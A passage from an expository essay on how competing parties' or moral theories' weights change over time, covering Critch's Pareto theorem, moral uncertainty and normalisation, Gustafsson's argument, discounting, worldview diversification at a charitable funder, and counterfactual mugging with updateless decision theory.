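Desai and colleagues also studied how the losing party would see its prospects, because a party that expects little from the agent may be tempted to end the cooperation. At each point on the agent's path, they ran 100 simulations based on the losing party's own model. When Party 2 lost, it would have kept expecting a good result until the agent turned away from Party 2's goal, when its estimate fell sharply. Party 1, in the case where it lost, would have known the outcome after the first slip. The agent was designed to follow the theorem, so its behaviour illustrates the result but doesn't test whether real parties would accept it.

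Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, point out that contracts between parties with different beliefs tend to settle bets implicitly. They suggest that making these bets explicit could make negotiations more successful, provided that the parties still uphold the contract once the bets are settled. Bob, for example, would want to renegotiate after the robot sees a red cake, but Alice would not.

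The theorem also does not determine the starting weights. A policy that serves only party 1 can be Pareto optimal, and Critch notes that a given pair of weights may give one party a result it likes less than no agreement. He adds that parties may have reasons to misreport their beliefs or exaggerate what they could get without an agreement.

### Moral intuitions as evidence

*Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty* (Hänni and Popper, 2023) applies the theorem to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The parties are now moral theories, and the relevant observations are the person's moral intuitions. The theories agree about all ordinary facts but predict different intuitions. For example, a theory on which animals matter might predict that the person will feel guilty after killing one.

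Under a Pareto-optimal policy, each theory's effective weight is its starting weight times the probability it gave to the person's intuitions so far. If the starting weights are credences, this amounts to updating the credences by Bayes's rule and maximising the credence-weighted sum of the theories' utilities. The units of those utilities stay fixed, so moral evidence changes only the credences.

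In one of their examples, a person has 20% credence in a theory that counts animal suffering and 80% in one that doesn't. Eating meat scores −90 on the first theory and 10 on the second, and abstaining scores 0 on both. The expected score of eating meat is 0.2 × (−90) + 0.8 × 10 = −10, so the person should abstain.

Suppose the person then has the intuition that animal suffering doesn't matter. If both theories imply that such intuitions are wrong 10% of the time, this intuition had a probability of 0.1 under the first theory and 0.9 under the second. The credences become about 2.7% and 97.3%, and the expected score of eating meat rises to about 7.3. The person should now eat meat, although the stakes under each theory haven't changed.

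Errors in our intuitions may have a common cause, so Hänni and Popper warn against counting the same evidence twice. Someone who feels that eating meat at dinner is wrong will probably feel the same about a late-night snack. The second intuition adds little evidence, because if animals don't matter, the same bias could explain both. Asking the same question five times and treating the answers as independent, with a 10% error rate, would change the ratio of credences by a factor of 9⁵, or about 59,000.

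They also use the theorem to assess My Favourite Theory, the rule of following only the theory in which one has the most credence. Choosing one theory and following it for life is Pareto optimal, since it gives that theory all the weight. Switching whenever a different theory comes to have the most credence generally isn't Pareto optimal, because it can miss trades between early and late choices like the one in Lloyd's example.

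### Spurious unanimity

Alice and Bob both expect to gain from their bet, but only because they disagree about the cake's colour. The bet gives them a total of 30 units of utility whether the cake looks red or green, while an equal split gives them 40. The economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity and argued that it has much less moral force than agreement based on shared beliefs. In a well-known example from Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler, two men agree to fight a duel because each is confident of winning.

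Gilboa and his co-authors proposed in 2004 that a group should be required to respect unanimous preferences only when its members agree about the relevant probabilities. Under their assumptions, the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its probabilities must be a weighted average of theirs.

Pooling Alice's and Bob's beliefs equally gives each colour a probability of 1/2. The bet is then worth 15 to each of them, so the robot should split the cake. With equal weights on their utilities, the split is better whatever the pooled probability, because its total is always 40, compared with 30 for the bet. Once the robot uses the same probabilities for both parties, the factors P₁(h) and P₂(h) cancel, and the weight on each utility stays constant. After seeing red, the robot can still give Alice's model more credence when predicting later events, but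 she gets no more cake for having been right.

However, pooling overrides a preference that Alice and Bob share. If they are free to reject the robot, they may do so, or bet with each other privately. Critch wanted to make joint control attractive to parties who could otherwise build competing machines, so each party's own expectations matter for his purpose. A third party responsible for Alice's and Bob's welfare has more reason to pool their beliefs.

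Critch's theorem also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she should treat his prediction as information. Critch suggests she might accept a lower starting weight in return for that evidence. Once they share what they know, they may have little disagreement left to bet on.

The objection doesn't apply to Tom and Eve's deal or to the negotiated plan in the two-world example. In both cases, the parties agree about the odds, so pooling their beliefs would change nothing.

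It also has less force against Hänni and Popper's use of the theorem. Alice and Bob have no reason to think the colour of the cake shows whose utility function is right. But a person unsure between moral theories, who thinks intuitions are evidence about which is correct, is in the position of Critch's fictional agent. If that person replaced the theories' different predictions with a single average, no intuition could change their credences.

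### How discounting moves the weights

Effective weights can also move when the parties agree on every fact. A discount factor is the number by which a party multiplies utility for each year of delay. Suppose a patient party has a yearly factor of 0.99, an impatient party has 0.95, and they have equal weights at the start. From the starting date, the relative weight of the patient party's utility in year t is

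(0.99/0.95)ᵗ

This is about 1.5 after 10 years, 7.9 after 50 and 62 after 100. The change is entirely predictable and involves no new information.

Suppose that in year 50 the agent can produce 1 unit of utility for the patient party or 3 units for the impatient one. At the start, the first option is worth 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605 and the second 3 × 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.231, so the agent plans to help the patient party. If in year 50 it resets the weights to be equal, it compares 1 with 3 and helps the impatient party instead, which makes its plan dynamically inconsistent.

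Resetting can also leave both parties worse off. Suppose the agent has one unit of utility to divide now and another in 50 years. If it divides each unit equally, the present values are about 0.80 for the patient party and 0.54 for the impatient one. If it instead gives the impatient party 0.7 of the first unit, and the patient party the remaining 0.3 and all of the second unit, the values rise to about 0.91 for the patient party and 0.70 for the impatient one. The impatient party gives up later influence in exchange for more influence now, much as A and B trade influence between worlds.

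### Why a group can't have one constant discount rate

Jackson and Yariv (2012), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, analyze groups whose members share the same stream of consumption, such as a household or a committee. In their example, Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 per period and Patience has 0.8. The group gives them equal weight and chooses between 10 units now and 15 next period. Taking 10 now scores 10, and waiting scores 15 × (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 9.75, so the group takes the 10.

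If both options come one period later, the 10 units score 6.5 and the 15 units score 6.675, so the group plans to wait. When that period arrives, a group that resets its weights faces the original choice again and takes the 10. Jackson and Yariv proved that every weighted sum of the utilities of members with different discount factors has this present bias, a tendency to be less patient about immediate choices than about distant ones. If the members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group multiplies utility in period t by 1/t.

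They also proved, more generally, that if all the members have different discount factors, any collective utility function that respects unanimity and is time consistent must adopt one member's discount factor and ignore the others. Their definition of time consistency requires that the ranking of two plans stay the same if the group postpones both by one period and adds the same consumption before each. By an earlier result of the economist Tjalling Koopmans, this condition and a related one together imply that the group has a single constant discount factor.

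Using the average of the members' discount factors can violate unanimity. Suppose one member has a factor of 0 and another has a factor of 1, and consumption over three periods could be (1, 1, 1) or (1.1, 0.4, 1.6). If utility equals consumption, the first member's total rises from 1 to 1.1 under the second plan, and the other member's rises from 3 to 3.1. With the average factor of 0.5, the total falls from 1.75 to 1.7, so the group rejects a plan that both members prefer. A similar pair of plans exists for any constant factor that doesn't belong to a member.

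Voting doesn't solve the problem. Jackson and Yariv showed that if a voting rule never sides with one member against all the others, it produces cycles for some combinations of discount factors.

### Time consistency and time invariance

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that such impossibility results run together properties that a group can have separately. Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, gives the definitions, which come from the economist Yoram Halevy:

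- Stationarity means that, from any one date, delaying two options by the same amount doesn't change which is better.
- Time invariance means that the group ranks options in the same way at every date, provided that the delays from that date are the same.
- Time consistency means that the group's ranking of two options with fixed calendar dates doesn't change as time passes.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. A person with a constant discount factor has all three, so we can't tell from such people's choices which property matters for a group. A group that gives weight to members with different discount factors can't have stationary preferences, so it must give up time invariance or time consistency.

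| | Keeps its starting weights | Resets its weights every period |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | No | No |
| Time invariance | No | Yes |
| Time consistency | Yes | No |

Constantine and Patience can follow their plan if they keep their starting weights. In the second period, their effective weights are 0.5 and 0.8. Taking 10 units then scores 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13, and waiting for 15 scores 15 × (0.5² + 0.8²) = 13.35, so they wait as planned.

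Giving up time invariance makes the group's choices depend on when the arrangement began. In the first period, Constantine and Patience would take 10 units immediately, but in the second they would turn down the same offer. If the parties with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95 had started with equal weights 50 years ago, the patient party would now have 7.9 times the other's weight, while parties starting today would have equal weights. This makes it hard to choose the imaginary starting date for counterfactual normalising, because the further back the agent places it, the closer the patient party comes to having all the weight.

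### Weights as part of the state

Alcalá works out how such a group could manage its wealth. The members pool their capital and decide each period how much to save, how much to consume and how to divide the consumption. The model treats the weights as a state variable, which is a quantity that the group carries from one period to the next, like its stock of capital. If θᵢ is member i's current weight and δᵢ is the member's discount factor, the next weight is

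θᵢδᵢ / (θ₁δ₁ + … + θₙδₙ)

The rule for updating the weights has the same form as Bayes's rule, with discount factors in place of probabilities. A planner who knows the current capital and weights can continue the original plan without any other record of the past. If the planner inherits only the capital and assumes equal weights, the plan changes.

This is a form of early fixing, because the starting weights and the discount factors determine every later change in the effective weights, although Alcalá presents it as a departure from models with constant weights. At the start, a group that will keep its weights and one that will reset them evaluate the future identically, and they behave differently only in later periods.

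In Alcalá's model, the group's discount factor is the weighted average of its members' factors. For two members with factors of 0.99 and 0.95, it starts at 0.97, reaches about 0.985 after 50 years and continues to approach 0.99. Consumption shifts to the patient member more slowly the more the members dislike uneven consumption over time. If each member's utility is the logarithm of consumption, the patient member's share rises from 50% to 89% in 50 years. If they dislike unevenness twice as much, by the usual measure, it rises to only 74%.

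Over time, the most patient member's weight approaches 1 and everyone else's approaches 0, although no weight that starts positive ever reaches 0. The impatient members benefit from having more influence early on. They lose it later even though, unlike Bob when the cake turns out to be red, they weren't wrong about the facts. At that point they would do better if the group reset the weights.

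## Recomputing the weights at intervals

Once the impatient members of a group have lost their influence, they would gain if the group reset the weights. An agent that renormalises makes such resets routine. At each review, it goes through the same steps:

1. It updates its probabilities, and its credences if the values are moral theories, and lists the options still open.
2. It works out every option's expected utility by each value and recalculates each divisor N, such as the range or the standard deviation.
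3. It divides each utility by its new divisor, multiplies by the credence and picks the option with the highest total.
4. It acts on that choice until the next review, then discards the divisors and starts again.

Between reviews, the agent behaves as if it had fixed its weights. Suppose the agent in the two-world example reviews its weights every January and learns in February that the world is large. Using January's divisors of 50 and 1, it puts all its effort into A for the next eleven months. The following January, it recalculates the divisors as 99 and 1 and returns to an even split. With monthly reviews, it would have put all its effort into A for at most a month.

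The main advantage of recomputing is that no value permanently loses its influence because of an old estimate. In the two-world example, A keeps half the effort even if the world is small, instead of losing it all. The agent also needs no commitment and no record of the past, since it can calculate the weights from its present beliefs and options.

Recomputing the weights can leave both values worse off in expectation than a plan made before the news would, as the even split does in the two-world example. A similar loss occurs when the news is about ethics, and it affects many rules besides normalisation.

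### Gustafsson's argument

In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a person with equal credence in two moral theories, T₁ and T₂. A new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but the person doesn't yet know which. Reading it will raise their credence in the theory it supports to 1/2 + ε, where ε is between 0 and 1/4. They will then have to go "up" or "down", and the results will depend on which theory the paper supports.

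| | Value by T₁ | Value by T₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Paper favours T₁, go up | 5 | 1 |
| Paper favours T₁, go down | 4 | 4 |
| Paper favours T₂, go up | 1 | 5 |
| Paper favours T₂, go down | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the paper favours T₁. The range is then 1 for T₁ and 3 for T₂. After range normalisation, going up scores 1 by T₁ and 0 by T₂, and going down scores the reverse. Weighted by credence, going up scores 1/2 + ε and going down scores 1/2 − ε, so the person goes up. By symmetry, they also go up if the paper favours T₂.

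Now consider the plan of going up in either case, judged before the person reads the paper. If T₁ is right, the paper is more likely to favour it, and Bayes's rule puts the probability at 1/2 + ε. The plan's expected value according to T₁ is therefore

(1/2 + ε) × 5 + (1/2 − ε) × 1 = 3 + 4ε

Going down in either case is worth 4. Since ε is less than 1/4, going down is better according to T₁, and the same calculation holds for T₂. If ε is 0.1, for example, both theories value the plan the person follows at 3.4 and the alternative at 4. Each comparison is made within a single theory, so the theories don't need a common unit.

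The loss arises because the weights move in the wrong direction. When the paper favours T₁, T₁ has 1 unit at stake and T₂ has 3, so normalisation gives a unit of T₁ three times the weight of a unit of T₂. When the paper favours T₂, the stakes and weights are reversed. Each theory therefore gets its greatest weight when it has the least at stake, and a small advantage in credence is then enough for it to gain 1 unit while the other theory loses 3.

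Gustafsson also gives a longer version in which the choice doesn't depend on which theory the paper favours, since that dependence may seem odd. A separate chance event with even odds determines whether the risky option is worth 7 according to T₁ and 1 according to T₂, or the reverse. The safe option is worth 6 according to both. A person who normalises takes the risky option only when it is worth 7 according to the theory the paper favours. This plan has an expected value of 5 + 3ε according to each theory, compared with 6 for always choosing the safe option, so it is worse according to both whenever ε is less than 1/3.

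### Which rules the argument affects

Gustafsson originally made the argument against My Favourite Theory, the rule of following whichever theory currently has the most credence. The argument also applies to choosing the option most likely to be right, and to the Borda rule, which scores an option by how many alternatives each theory ranks below it, minus the number ranked above it. With only two options, variance normalisation gives the same answer as range normalisation, so it fails too.

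For the Borda rule and the two normalisations, the result depends on which options the person uses to calculate the scores or units:

| Options used | Result |
|---|---|
| Those available in the present choice | The person follows a plan that is worse by every theory |
| All possible options | The rule can break down, since there may be infinitely many options and some theories have no best or worst one |
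| All plans available at a chosen starting point | The person goes down in both cases, but because of options that are no longer available |

Renormalising, as described above, uses the options in the first row. Gustafsson thinks using the plans in the last row is also a mistake, because an option a person can no longer take should not affect what they ought to do now.

Maximising expected value avoids both problems if the exchange rate between the theories never changes. Suppose 1 unit of T₁ always counts as much as 4 units of T₂, and ε is 0.1. If the paper favours T₁, going up gains 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and loses 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.3, so the person goes up. If it favours T₂, going up gains 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.15 and loses 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so they go down. This plan is worth 4.6 by T₁ and 2.8 by T₂. This is a poor result for T₂, but no other plan is better by both theories.

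Gustafsson admits that any such rate may be arbitrary. Even if all theories measured value on one universal scale, two versions of utilitarianism could differ only in the size they assigned to every moral difference. The usual arguments for utilitarianism give no reason to prefer either version, so the way we divided our credence between them would be arbitrary too. He concludes that maximising with an arbitrary but constant rate might still be our best approach, unless rationality requires us to be certain of one moral theory.

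Changing weights can also cause trouble within a single decision. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) describes a firefighting robot that can save either a store of insulin or an unconscious patient. One form of utilitarianism values saving the insulin at 1 and the patient at 0, and another values them at 4 and 3, so both rank the insulin higher. The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in the first theory and 0.4 in the second. It has too little computing power to predict consequences well, so it reduces its credence in a theory wherever the theory's verdict depends on such predictions. The credence is not reduced only for the second theory's verdict on the patient, which follows a simple rule.

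For the insulin, both credences shrink by the same factor, so they remain 0.6 and 0.4 after rescaling, and the score is 2.2. For the patient, they become about 0.13 and 0.87, and the score is 2.61. The robot therefore saves the patient, although both theories prefer the insulin. Szabo and Modgil don't consider this a flaw and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found in every group reverses when the groups are combined. But the robot could treat its poor predictions as uncertainty about the facts and keep one set of credences for both options. Unlike the robot, an agent that renormalises uses one set of weights within each decision, so it can violate unanimity only across decisions.

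### Narrow and broad normalisation

Broad normalisation, which sets the units from all the options an agent might ever face, seems the obvious remedy. MacAskill and Ord helped develop it with Cotton-Barratt, but in *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) tentatively prefer narrow normalisation, which uses only the options in the present decision. Their main practical reason is that people can roughly list the options in front of them but have little idea how an option ranks among all conceivable ones.

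The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objects that narrow units change from one decision to the next. MacAskill and colleagues reply, much as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues did, that this is a problem only if the units are meant to represent how theories really compare.

A harder problem is that removing an option the agent wouldn't have chosen can change the choice. In one example, Jason has to hire one of three applicants and has credence in three moral views. The example includes only each view's ranking of the applicants, but we can add utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for each view's first, second and third choices.

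| View | Credence | Applicant A | Applicant B | Applicant C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue theory | 30% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Non-consequentialism | 30% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Consequentialism | 40% | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The three views have the same range and variance, so they need no rescaling. The scores are 1.0 for A, 0.9 for B and 1.1 for C, so Jason should hire C. If A then withdraws and Jason keeps the same units, C still beats B by 1.1 to 0.9. If he renormalises, the range for consequentialism is still 2 but the other two ranges have fallen to 1, so consequentialism loses half its weight relative to the other views. B now wins by 0.6 to 0.4, although nothing about B or C has changed.

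MacAskill and colleagues don't find this decisive. They cite work by Arif Ahmed arguing that cyclical preferences don leave an agent open to being led through a series of choices to something strictly worse than it started with. The worry that rules of this type encourage tactical voting doesn't apply, since a moral theory can't misreport its ranking. Gustafsson disputes Ahmed's argument, and his own example doesn't depend on cycles. In it, the person makes one choice after reading the paper, and the plan behind that choice is worse according to both theories.

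Whether broad normalisation avoids Gustafsson's argument depends on how it handles the enormous set of possible options. MacAskill and colleagues give each option a measure, or size, and the measures add up to 1. This can make the variance finite even for a theory with no best or worst option. It also prevents the weights from changing when an agent describes its options in more detail. In one of their examples, two theories each have a variance of 54 over four options. Splitting one option into two that differ only trivially raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2. If the two new options share the original's measure, both variances stay at 54.

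If the measure reflects the agent's current beliefs about which options it will face, the units change as it learns, and Gustafsson thinks the original problem returns. If the measure comes from a fundamental prior, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed, the units stay fixed and the agent avoids the loss, but it no longer renormalises. Gustafsson also finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do today depends on the probabilities they would have assigned before seeing any evidence.

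### Foresight and precommitment

Armstrong would normalise only once because the procedure is time-inconsistent, so an agent that repeats it will make plans and then abandon them. In Gustafsson's example, a person applies range normalisation to whole plans before reading the paper. The two theories have equal ranges, and the plan to go down in either case has the highest total. After reading the paper, the person recalculates and goes up.

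*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) describes the same pattern in a consumer who reviews a spending plan at intervals and discounts each pleasure according to how far away it is. Unless the discount rate is constant, the consumer follows only the start of each plan before replacing it. Strotz called a person who doesn't foresee this a spendthrift. A person who does foresee it can either bind themselves in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or choose the best plan that they will actually carry out.

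Foresight doesn't help much with renormalising. In Gustafsson's example, the person makes no choice before reading the paper, so they can predict that they will go up but can't adjust for it. If they could bind themselves to going down, both theories would gain 0.6 when ε is 0.1, but they would then be giving up renormalising for that decision.

They might also refuse to read the paper. In the longer version of the example, an uninformed person has equal credence in the two theories, so the risky and safe options tie after normalisation. If they break the tie by choosing the safe option, each theory gets 6 instead of 5.3. A person who foresees that they will renormalise can therefore have a reason to avoid free evidence about ethics.

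Foresight can also make long projects pointless. In Armstrong's example, a utility that is almost settled regains a lot of weight once its main question is closed. If the person expects this to make them miss a day of the ten-year project, they have no reason to start it.

### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a different response, called resolute choice. A resolute person adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even if another plan looks better later. In Gustafsson's example, they would go down regardless of which theory the paper favoured. Strotz would have rejected this, since he thought it irrational to follow a plan only because it had once been the best. Bradley and Stefánsson write in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that most decision theorists think rationality requires people to allow for their future choices, as Strotz's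 far-sighted consumer does, rather than to be resolute.

Gustafsson objects that resolute choice requires a person to ignore moral evidence that arrives after they have made the plan, and that it gives special authority to one moment for no clear reason.

The objection about evidence has less force against a weighted sum than against My Favourite Theory, because a person can keep the units they set at the start and still update their credences. In the example, the starting units are equal. If the paper favours T₁ and ε is 0.1, going up scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 and going down scores 4, so the person goes down on the basis of their current credences. The objection about the special moment remains, because a normalisation at another date could have produced different units.

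### Machina's mother

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) gives a version of Diamond's example in which a mother tosses a coin to decide whether her daughter, Abigail, or her son, Benjamin, gets a treat she can't divide. Benjamin loses and, like Bob, asks for another toss, arguing that she prefers tossing. She refuses, telling him he has had his chance.

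The demand for a second toss seems reasonable only if we assume that a choice should depend just on what can still happen. Bradley and Stefánsson call this assumption consequentialism, in a narrower sense than the moral theory of that name. Machina rejects it for people like the mother. Benjamin bore the risk of losing, and that risk still matters after the toss. Unlike a resolute person, the mother doesn't have to act against her present preferences, because those preferences take the earlier toss into account.

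Bradley and Stefánsson defend her attitude by suggesting that a half-chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good. Giving each child a half-chance is then better than giving one of them the good for certain. They argue that someone who values chances this way can be rational and dynamically consistent.

The same reasoning can support keeping an agreement in the two-world example. If A accepted nothing in the small world in return for most of the large one, and the world turns out to be small, A has already had its chance. Renormalising leaves this out because it uses only the options that remain. To follow Machina, the agent would have to keep a record of the risks each value had taken, much as a group with different discount rates has to carry its weights from one period to the next. But the mother actually tossed a coin. If the agent first thought about weights after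 learning the size of the world, it is less clear that A ever had such a chance.

### Dividing a charitable budget every year

The charitable funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, practises worldview diversification, which the essay *Worldview diversification* describes as putting significant resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible. One reason is that money spent on a single cause would soon achieve less and less. Another is that staff with experience of many causes make it easier to change course if the funder's best guess changes. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* quotes the funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, as saying that the internal logic of a cause can be compelling and "a little bit totalizing", so one may not want to follow it all the way.

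In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, NunoSempere (2023) criticises a simplified version of worldview diversification in which each cause gets the same amount of money every year. Like renormalising, this keeps each cause's influence constant as the stakes change, although it isn't a weighted sum. We can infer an exchange rate between causes from the grants the funder accepts and rejects. Call a unit of good in one cause a green and a unit in the other a red. If the funder prefers 10 greens to 2 reds, and 3 reds to 5 greens, then one green must be worth between 0.2 and 0.6 reds.

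The next year brings worse green projects and better red ones, but the budgets stay the same. Suppose the funder now supports a project that produces 2 greens and turns down one of equal cost that would produce 4 reds. For that choice to make sense, a green must now be worth at least 2 reds. If all these grants cost the same, the funder could have chosen the 5 greens in the first year and the 4 reds in the second, and ended up with 5 greens and 4 reds instead of 2 greens and 3 reds.

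NunoSempere considers letting the worldviews trade, or agree on a fixed exchange rate, but dislikes that the rate would depend on each side's bargaining position. He would rather estimate how much the funder values each kind of result and use those estimates across all causes and years. He acknowledges that this isn't yet possible. Such estimates are fairly advanced in global health, but only beginning for animal welfare and very rudimentary for work on the long-term future.

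Richard Ngo replied that the missed gains come from fixed annual budgets and would arise even with only one worldview. Each worldview could save money for better years or borrow from its own future budget. In the example, the green side would spend some of its second-year money in the first year, and the red side would save some of its first-year money for the second. This would produce the same gain without an exchange rate.

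Ngo also supported trade between worldviews, but warned that it could undermine the protection that separate budgets are meant to provide. A worldview focused on the risks of AI might become more alarmed every year and keep borrowing from one focused on factory farming, promising to repay the money when it became less alarmed. If its judgment was badly wrong, it might never become less alarmed, and so never repay. The worldview could state in advance what evidence would make it more or less alarmed, but Ngo thought working out suitable predictions would take a lot of new intellectual work. NunoSempere answered that without such trades, the funder would give up more and more protection from catastrophe, by the alarmed worldview's estimate, for each unit of animal welfare.

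He gave a more extreme example in which only one koala survives and the funder spends its whole animal budget on it. Michael St. Jules responded that this is a reason to define the budgets by worldview rather than by cause. A worldview that gives weight to animals generally gives weight to humans too, so its money would move to humans if there were little left to do for animals. The weight it gives a salmon relative to a human could change with new evidence, but not simply because a dollar now helped fewer salmon. NunoSempere accepted the point about how the funder defines its budgets. St. Jules also objected that estimating relative values across worldviews assumes a common scale, which moral uncertainty leaves us without.

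In the comments on *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Karthik Tadepalli raised two practical difficulties with equalising the value of the last dollar across causes and years. The total budget changes, so the last dollar should achieve more in a lean year than in a rich one. Organisations also need fairly steady funding, and few could survive if the budget for animal welfare went from $100 million to $20 million and then to $300 million. NunoSempere suggested forecasting the value of future grants, treating committed money differently from uncommitted money, and rebalancing every few years.

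## Acting on an agreement that was never made

A funder can settle the terms of trade between its worldviews before it knows what next year's projects will look like. But people who combine competing values often start thinking about weights only after learning facts that favour one value over another. If the agent in the two-world example first considers the question after learning that the world is small, it has no agreement between A and B to keep. An earlier agreement would have had a better expected outcome by the standards of both values, and under counterfactual normalising the agent acts as if it had made one. This now leads to a worse outcome by A's standards, so an advocate of A could reasonably ask why the agent should follow an agreement it never made.

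### Paying after the coin has landed

Vladimir Nesov's thought experiment *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) raises the same question about money. Omega, a being that is always honest and can predict what anyone would do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks a person for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives them $10,000, but only if it predicts that they would have paid after tails. The person learns about the game only once the coin has landed tails and Omega is asking for the money.

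At that point, paying costs $100 and brings nothing in return. But judged before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Someone who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if they refused to pay. Nesov excludes this by having the person learn of the game too late. He also stipulates that they will never meet Omega again, and that there is no significant number of parallel worlds in which the coin landed heads and another version of them collects the money.

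One commenter judged paying as a policy, and defended it by imagining that the coin had landed heads. Suppose Omega then says that it would have handed over $10,000, but predicted that the person would refuse to pay after tails. The person would wish they were someone who pays, and being such a person means paying when the coin lands tails. Another commenter, judging the single act, replied that the coin has already landed and the offer won't recur, so paying can't improve anyone's chances.

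In a symmetrical version, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid if it had landed the other way. People who pay end up $9,900 ahead, and people who refuse get nothing. This makes paying look like a good habit, but the case is easier than Nesov's because people who pay receive the prize in the same world.

The best policy also depends on which other situations a person might meet. A commenter invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. If a person will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars and refusing is worth 10,000p. Paying is the better policy only if p is below about 0.33. Someone who signs a contract in advance also has to guess which situations they will meet.

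### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Five months later, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) described what is now called updateless decision theory, which recommends paying. Dai models the agent as a program, S, whose input is everything the agent remembers and observes. The world is a larger program that runs S, perhaps in several places. The agent works out how the world would run if S gave each possible output for its present input, and chooses the output with the highest expected utility.

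An ordinary agent would first update on its observations, setting the probability of everything they rule out to zero. Dai's agent skips this step, so in the mugging it still counts the case in which it would have won, even though it can see that the coin went the other way. It starts with $100. If it is disposed to pay, it ends with $0 when Omega asks for money and $10,100 otherwise, an average of $5,050. If it is disposed to refuse, it has $100 either way.

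McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula for a later version, in which the agent chooses a whole policy at once. A policy f assigns an act to every possible observation, and its expected utility is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

The sum is over every possible history E of the world. U(E) is the utility of E, and M(f, E) is the probability the agent assigns to E, assuming the agent follows f. The agent finds the best policy without using any observations, then does what that policy prescribes for what it observes.

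An updateless agent can still learn from evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an urn contains 5 red balls and 5 white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red and scores points for accuracy. The best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those left, so the agent says 1/2 before the first draw and, if that ball is red, 4/9 before the second. An agent that updates would give the same answers. The two kinds of agent differ when what an agent would do after one observation affects how well it does after another, as it does when Omega predicts the agent's choice.

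*Updateless Decision Theory* explains how the two most common decision theories lead to a reversal in Nesov's case. Causal decision theory judges acts by their effects, and evidential decision theory judges them by what they are evidence for. Someone who follows either theory would see the value of agreeing to pay Omega if asked before the coin toss, but refuses to pay after it lands tails.

In the two-world example, A's position in the small world resembles that of the person who lost the toss. Compared with an even split, the negotiated plan gives A 0.5 less there and 39.6 more in the large world. However, no Omega connects the two worlds. A's sacrifice makes sense only as part of a policy the agent would also have followed in the large world.

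Updateless decision theory starts from a single utility function, so it doesn't specify how to weigh A against B. An agent whose weights were already fixed would make the same choice in each world whether or not it updated, because effort in one world has no effect in the other. Updatelessness matters earlier, when the agent decides which state of knowledge to use in setting the weights.

### Actual, missed and imagined commitments

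Arguments for acting on an agreement that nobody made can rest on claims of very different strength.

| Claim | Who was ignorant of the facts | Example with Omega's coin |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the commitments you made | You were, and you made a promise or plan | You signed the $1,000 contract before the toss |
| Act as you would have committed | You were, but you made no plan | You first heard of the game after the toss |
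| Act as an imagined ignorant agent would have committed | Nobody, as far as you know | You have known all your life that the coin landed tails |

Actual commitments are the easiest to defend, because someone made a promise and often someone else relied on it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a way to extend this reasoning to missed commitments, by treating them as cooperation with one's past self. The post presents this as separate from decision theory, so that people who find the theory's advice absurd might still accept it. But this explanation only works if one's past self was uncertain.

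In his puzzle about the moral parliament, Dai could remember a time when the universe seemed capable of unlimited computation, and ask what deal his delegates would have made then. Someone who grew up with the newer cosmology never had that uncertainty. If people are bound by deals their past selves would have made, but not by deals that depend on uncertainty they never had, then the two should weigh the long-term future differently today, even if they have the same evidence and credences. To avoid this odd result, either both should ignore the deal, or the younger person should honor it as if they had once been uncertain too.

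### Sharing a pizza

Lukas Gloor applied updatelessness to the choice of weights in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with reducing suffering. He imagines sharing a pizza with a brother who likes pizza less and is less hungry. Both brothers would have done better in expectation if, before knowing which of them would be hungrier, they had agreed to give that person more, even though an equal split seems fair.

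Suppose the pizza has eight slices, and each brother values a slice at 2 when he is the hungrier one and at 1 otherwise. If each is equally likely to be hungrier, an equal split gives him an expected utility of ½ × 8 + ½ × 4 = 6. A rule that gives the hungrier brother six slices raises this to ½ × 12 + ½ × 2 = 7. Once they know who is hungrier, the other brother gets a utility of 2 by following the rule, instead of the 4 he would get from an equal split.

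Gloor treats hunger and taste alike, but they differ. On earlier days, neither brother knew who would be hungrier at this dinner, so they missed a real opportunity to agree. If one brother likes pizza more because of his genes, they never had that opportunity. They would have to imagine not knowing which brother they were, and compare one person's enjoyment with the other's. With hunger, each only has to compare his own enjoyment on different evenings.

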